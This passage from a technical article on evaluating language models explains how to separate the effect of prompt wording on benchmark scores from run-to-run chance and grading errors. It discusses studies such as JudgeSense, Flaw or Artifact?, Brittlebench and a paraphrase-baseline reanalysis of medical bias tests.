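- For flips, which direction counts and what the tester divided by.
- The version and settings of the model, the number of runs per wording and the grader.
- The number of items and a margin of error. With 100 items, a robust accuracy of 60% has a margin of about 10 points either way.

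*MEQA* (2025), a scheme for rating benchmarks, gives low marks to benchmarks that report only the best prompt's accuracy. To get high marks, a benchmark must report several scores and their distribution over prompts. Testers can go further by publishing the model's answer and its result for every item and wording. Readers could then calculate whichever score suits their purpose, remove variants they consider invalid and compare two models on the same wordings.

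## Separating the effect of wording from chance and grading errors

A model can be marked wrong on a reworded question because the new wording misled it, because its answers vary from run to run, or because the grader misjudged a correct reply. The scores in the previous section count all three as failures. A tester has to measure the last two causes to find out how many failures are due to wording.

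### How chance lowers a worst-case score

Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability 0.9 on every run, whatever the wording. A tester tries ten variants of each question and runs each variant once. The probability that all ten answers are right is

$$0.9^{10}\approx 0.35.$$

Average accuracy is 90%, but measured robust accuracy is only 35%, even though rewording has no effect in this example. The 35% fairly describes how often the model gets all ten attempts right, but it doesn't measure the effect of wording. A tester might wrongly attribute the 55-point gap to rewording.

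A repeat baseline measures how much of the loss comes from chance. If a model has an independent 90% chance of answering each variant of a question correctly, it will get all ten variants right on $0.9^{10}\approx35\%$ of questions. To get the baseline, the tester runs the original wording ten times and counts the questions that the model gets right every time. That share is also 35%, so the loss from wording is zero. If two of the ten variants were harder, and the model got them right only half the time, it would get all ten right on $0.9^8\times0.5^2\approx11\%$ of questions, and the loss from wording would be 24 percentage points.

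The original input and the reworded versions must have the same total number of runs. With only three runs of the original, the baseline would be 73%, and the tester would report a loss of 38 points that comes entirely from the unequal number of runs.

Adding questions to the test doesn't reduce this bias, because it arises within each question, though it does reduce the bias in worst-variant accuracy. For the model above, the lowest of ten accuracies would be about 85% on a test of 100 questions and 89.5% on a test of 10,000.

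Average accuracy doesn't show the size of the bias either. A model that always gets the same 90% of questions right has the same average and no bias. Real models fall in between, so the tester has to do the repeats, as Hou and colleagues did for their search on school mathematics problems.

Chance also distorts the split of variance into items and wording. Let $p_{it}$ be the probability that the model is right on item $i$ in wording $t$, $p_i$ its average over the $T$ wordings and $\bar p$ the overall average. The full split has three parts:

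$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{items}}+\underbrace{\frac1{NT}\sum_{i,t}(p_{it}-p_i)^2}_{\text{wording}}+\underbrace{\frac1{NT}\sum_{i,t}p_{it}(1-p_{it})}_{\text{repeated runs}}.$$

Romanou and colleagues derive this version for Brittlebench but assume that the last part is close to zero. For the model that is right 90% of the time, all the variance is in the last part, but running sixteen wordings once each, as Romanou and colleagues did, would give a brittleness of about 94%. They therefore describe their figure for wording as an upper bound.

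### What greedy decoding does and does not remove

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Normally a program then draws a token at random using these probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, so in theory the same input always gives the same output.

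Even with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token, the same input may not always produce the same output. Computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on how many requests the machine processes together. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output may change too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares greedy decoding on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of a small reasoning model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of up to 9% across the twelve combinations. With 32-bit numbers the variation almost disappeared, but customers of a commercial service can't choose the number format.

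*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, gives a reason to use temperature 0 anyway. The remaining variation is mostly on items where the model gives two options nearly equal probability, whereas sampling can change any answer that has a probability below 1. Reasoning models vary more because an early difference can grow over a long output, and some of them can't be set to temperature 0. Early differences can also grow over long conversations, according to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), which also notes that Google calls its models' output only "mostly" deterministic.

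*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested the effect of temperature by having several models each grade 100 samples five times with the same instruction. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two ratings, was 0.89 at a temperature near zero and 0.39 at 0.7. Rewording the instruction at the near-zero temperature lowered agreement to about 0.40 on average. A tester who reworded the instruction at 0.7, without also repeating the original to get a baseline, could easily have blamed the wording for disagreement that chance alone would produce.

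Greedy decoding also changes what the test measures. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.55 in every wording. With greedy decoding it is always right and looks robust, but users who get sampled answers will see an error 45% of the time. If a rewording instead lowers the probability from 0.51 to 0.49, the greedy answer flips, while those users would see a difference of only two percentage points. A tester who wants to know what users experience should use the settings users get and repeat the runs.

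### Comparing rewording with repetition

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) is a benchmark for language models used as judges, with a repeat baseline for every item. Its 880 items cover four tasks: deciding whether a statement is factually correct, rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two responses. Each judge sees an item four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded version. One pair of instructions is "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?"

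The measure is the agreement between the two wordings minus the judge's agreement with itself. Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the probabilities that the judge gives verdict $k$ under the first and second wording. Two runs with different wordings agree with probability $\sum_k p_kq_k$. Two runs with the same wording agree with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$ or $\sum_k q_k^2$, depending on the wording. Subtracting the average of these two gives

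$$\sum_k p_kq_k-\frac12\Big(\sum_k p_k^2+\sum_k q_k^2\Big)=-\frac12\sum_k(p_k-q_k)^2.$$

The expected difference is zero if the wording has no effect and negative if it has any. A judge that answers at random has an expected difference of zero, so chance can't make rewording look harmful on average, whereas it can with a worst-case score.

But chance can hide much of the effect of rewording. Suppose a judge always says yes under one wording and always says no under the other. Its verdicts never agree across wordings and always agree across repeated runs of the same wording, so the difference between the two agreement rates is −1. Now suppose a noisier judge says yes 70% of the time under the first wording and 30% under the second. Its verdicts agree 42% of the time across wordings and 58% of the time across runs of the same wording, so the difference is only −0.16, although the rewording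 still reverses the likelier verdict.

The gap between a worst-case score and its repeat baseline shrinks in the same way. Suppose one of ten wordings always causes an error. A model that otherwise never fails loses 100 points of robust accuracy, while a model that is otherwise right 90% of the time loses only 35, falling from a baseline of 35% to zero. Noise increases the raw worst-case loss because every run is another chance to fail, but it reduces the loss measured from the baseline because it has already lowered the baseline.

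Bellibatlu and colleagues found this when they tested Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, both with direct requests and through an agent harness. The harness was a program that sent the items in batches of fifty and did not let them set the temperature.

| Task and set-up | Agreement between wordings | Agreement with itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness, direct | 0.956 | 1.000 | −0.044 |
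| Factual correctness, harness | 0.900 | 0.910 | −0.010 |
| Coherence, direct | 0.792 | 0.998 | −0.206 |
| Coherence, harness | 0.560 | 0.684 | −0.124 |

Haiku became less consistent in every respect in the harness, although the last column alone would suggest that it only became less sensitive to wording. One configuration of DeepSeek V4 Flash shows the problem even more clearly. Its difference on coherence was −0.002, but it agreed with itself on only 63% of the ratings, so rewording could not lower its agreement much further.

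For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret a difference when the judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. This rule left 87 of the 98 combinations of judge and task. Rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 points across the judges on coherence, 5.7 on factual correctness, 4.5 on preference and 3.4 on relevance. The cut-off depends on one of the two numbers in the subtraction, so it could bias the result. Without it, the drop on coherence would be 15.8 points, and the order of the tasks would stay the same.

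Several of the 25 judges came from the same developer and may share weaknesses. When the analysis allowed for this, the effect of rewording the instructions was clearly above 2 points, the smallest effect that Bellibatlu and colleagues considered meaningful, only for coherence and factual correctness. Much of the effect for coherence also comes from having five possible ratings, since merging them into high and low reduced it to 7.4 points. Nobody independently checked that the pairs of instructions ask for the same judgement, so some of the effect may come from differences in meaning.

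A tester who can run each wording many times doesn't have to rely on agreement. Fifty runs of each wording of the yes-or-no question would show roughly 70% yes under one and 30% under the other, a 40-point gap that is clear even with a noisy judge.

### When the grader causes the variation

Grading errors can be random or can depend on the wording. Random errors act like chance in the model's answers. If a grader wrongly rejects 1% of correct replies, independently, then a model that answers all twelve variants of a question correctly will still be marked wrong on at least one 11% of the time. Errors that depend on the wording are worse, because they can also shift average accuracy. For example, a new instruction might lead the model to write "I choose B" when the grader searches for "Answer: B".

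An early version of *JudgeSense* had a scoring error. One instruction asked whether a statement was correct and another asked whether it contained errors, so a judge that was right both times gave opposite answers, which the scoring counted as inconsistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues noticed that the resulting flip rate was almost the same for every judge, which suggested a fault in the test rather than in the judges.

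In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from grading. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. The multiple-choice templates reworded the instruction, changed the option labels and asked for the answer in different forms, but kept the question the same.

They graded the results in two ways. The first was likelihood scoring, the traditional method for multiple-choice questions, in which the model writes nothing and a program takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer. This can go wrong when the template changes what the model would naturally write first. If the prompt asks for a reply that begins "I have chosen option", the probability of a bare "B" may be a poor measure of the model's choice. The second way was to let the model write its reply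 and have Gemini 2.0 Flash decide whether it matched the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge's school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the model judge, accuracy averaged 90% and the standard deviation was 0.005. The rankings of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation rose less, from 0.15 to 0.50.

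A model judge isn't always necessary. For MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, and it gave rankings about as stable as the judge's. By contrast, the traditional score for NarrativeQA, a test about stories, counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks if the reference answer is "50 years".

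The judge can also add variation. The accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 0.020 when Gemini 2.0 Flash was the judge and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini was. Hua and colleagues gave the judge a fixed instruction on each benchmark, which keeps the sensitivity found in *JudgeSense* from adding differences between templates, though it could still affect the overall level of the scores.

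#### Stable averages and unstable items

Hua and colleagues also took a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark and had three students grade each of one model's answers under all twelve templates. The table shows the share of questions that received the same verdict under every template. The last column gives the students' agreement, measured by kappa.

| Benchmark | Model | Same verdict under all 12 templates | Agreement between graders |
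|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% | 0.78 |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% | 0.99 |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% | 0.99 |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% | 0.89 |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% | 0.69 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% | 0.91 |
| All six | | 73% | 0.90 |

These figures suggest that averages can be stable while individual items are not. Hua and colleagues present them as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness, but they support that claim less well. At least one template changed the verdict on 27% of the questions, and on nearly half of the 50 GPQA Diamond questions. Gemma-2's robust accuracy on those 50 can't be higher than 52%, and it is lower if the model got any of them wrong under every template.

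Some of the changes have causes other than wording. Gemma-2 was probably guessing on many of the GPQA questions, and a slight change in the prompt can change a guess. Some of the NarrativeQA changes may be grading errors, since the students agreed less there. On MATH, the templates also used different worked examples. Hua and colleagues treated greedy decoding as deterministic, so they didn't repeat runs to measure how many verdicts would change with the same prompt.

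### Two studies that seem to disagree

*Flaw or Artifact?* concludes that much of the reported sensitivity is an artefact of grading. Brittlebench, described in the previous section, reports that small changes to the input lower strong models' scores by several points. Differences between the two studies explain most of the apparent conflict.

| | Hua and colleagues | Romanou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
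| What changed | Instruction, option labels and answer format | Typos, spacing, padding, added context and paraphrases |
| Grading of multiple-choice answers | Likelihood scoring, compared with a model judge | A rule that reads the letter inside an answer tag |
| Runs per item and wording | One | One |
| Strongest models | GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 |
| Main result | Variation in average accuracy under each grader | Largest loss of accuracy, and the share of variance due to wording |

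The studies mostly agree where they overlap. Paraphrases lowered the scores of most models in Brittlebench by about a point or less, with GPT-5 as the main exception. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. When a model judged the answers, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of one point across Hua and colleagues' templates. Brittlebench's paraphrases raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score by two to three points. The large losses in Brittlebench came mainly from typos, odd spacing and padding, which Hua and colleagues did not test.

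Grading may still explain some of those losses. Brittlebench gives no credit for a correct answer outside the tag. Unreadable answers were a likely cause of Llama-3.1-8B's loss from padding with quotation marks. With worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy fell even lower, from 33.1% to 10.7%. A developer whose software needs the tag would count unreadable answers as real failures, but they don't show that the model misunderstood the questions.

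For Claude Opus 4.5, the results give a rough idea of the noise. Padding with spaces raised its accuracy by 1.5 points, and padding with line breaks raised it by 1.0. There is no obvious reason for either to help, so differences of this size may well be chance. Extra spaces inside the text lowered its accuracy by 6.5 points, which is unlikely to be chance alone.

Hua and colleagues' results therefore support the claim that, when only the template changes, a poor grader can create most of the variation in an average benchmark score. They don't show that typos are harmless or that individual answers are stable. Brittlebench supports the claim that heavy surface damage to the input lowers scores, even for strong models, when a program has to extract the answer. Neither study ran a repeat baseline, so Brittlebench doesn't show exactly how much of the variance comes from wording. Regrading its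 saved replies with a more flexible grader, and running the original questions as many times as the variants, would resolve much of the remaining uncertainty.

### Using paraphrases as the baseline

Paraphrases can also serve as a control in tests of other changes. Researchers often change one detail of a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and attribute any change in the answer to that detail, but the model may be reacting to the change in wording.

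Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where gender should not affect the diagnosis. A reasoning model with eight billion parameters changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased a sentence in each question, it changed its answer on 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. A model with 70 billion parameters changed its answer on 7.4% after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference. The study did not measure how often the models' answers change when these questions are repeated unchanged, so some of the changes in all four figures may be due to chance.

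#### Matching the size of the edit

Swapping a patient's gender may change one word, while a free paraphrase changes dozens. Larger edits cause more flips. In one test with paraphrases, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed tokens went from 5% to 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore matched the size of the two edits for each question. They calculated the share of tokens that the gender swap changed, then had GPT-5.2 reword the original, in up to 50 attempts, until the paraphrase changed nearly the same share. For a swap that changed one token, the matching paraphrase changed "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache".

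They then compared the two edits case by case. Let $d$ measure how far an edit moves the probabilities of the model's answers. For each case $i$ they calculated

$$\Delta_i=d(x_i,x_i^{\text{edit}})-d(x_i,x_i^{\text{paraphrase}})$$

and tested whether the average was above zero. A case on which the model is undecided will move under almost any edit, and subtracting within the case removes much of that variation. For flip rates, which give one number for the whole dataset, they repeatedly drew random samples of cases and recalculated the difference, always keeping the original, the edit and the paraphrase together.

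#### Reanalysing MedPerturb

Yang and colleagues retested the effects of gender and style reported in the MedPerturb study, using two Llama 3.1 models and 100 of the study's patient descriptions. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four edits, three questions, five measures and two models. Only five results remained significant under a stricter threshold that accounted for the number of tests.

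All five involved the smaller model and "colorful" language, such as exclamations and the word "really". They covered only two of the three questions, because several measures picked up the same effect. The paraphrases for these edits sometimes changed fewer tokens than the edits did, which may slightly exaggerate the result. The tests could not distinguish the effect of either gender edit from the effect of paraphrasing.

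Yang and colleagues also ran a repeat baseline, sampling each prompt ten times at temperature 0.7. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repetition did. In 12 of those 14, the edit did not change them significantly more than a paraphrase did. With only the repeat baseline, most of these effects would therefore have looked specific to gender or style. The two comparisons use different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole difference between the results.

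The tests can detect an obvious effect. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender flipped 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. But 100 cases are too few to rule out small effects. Paraphrases that accidentally change the meaning also raise the baseline, which makes a real effect harder to find.

Equal flip rates also don't rule out bias, because a flip rate doesn't show which way the answers changed. A gender swap that changes answers only towards less treatment can have the same flip rate as paraphrases that change them in both directions. Yang and colleagues tested direction on 4,472 short biographies by asking two models whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Making the person female flipped hardly any more answers than a paraphrase did, but it consistently shifted the models' probabilities away from professor.
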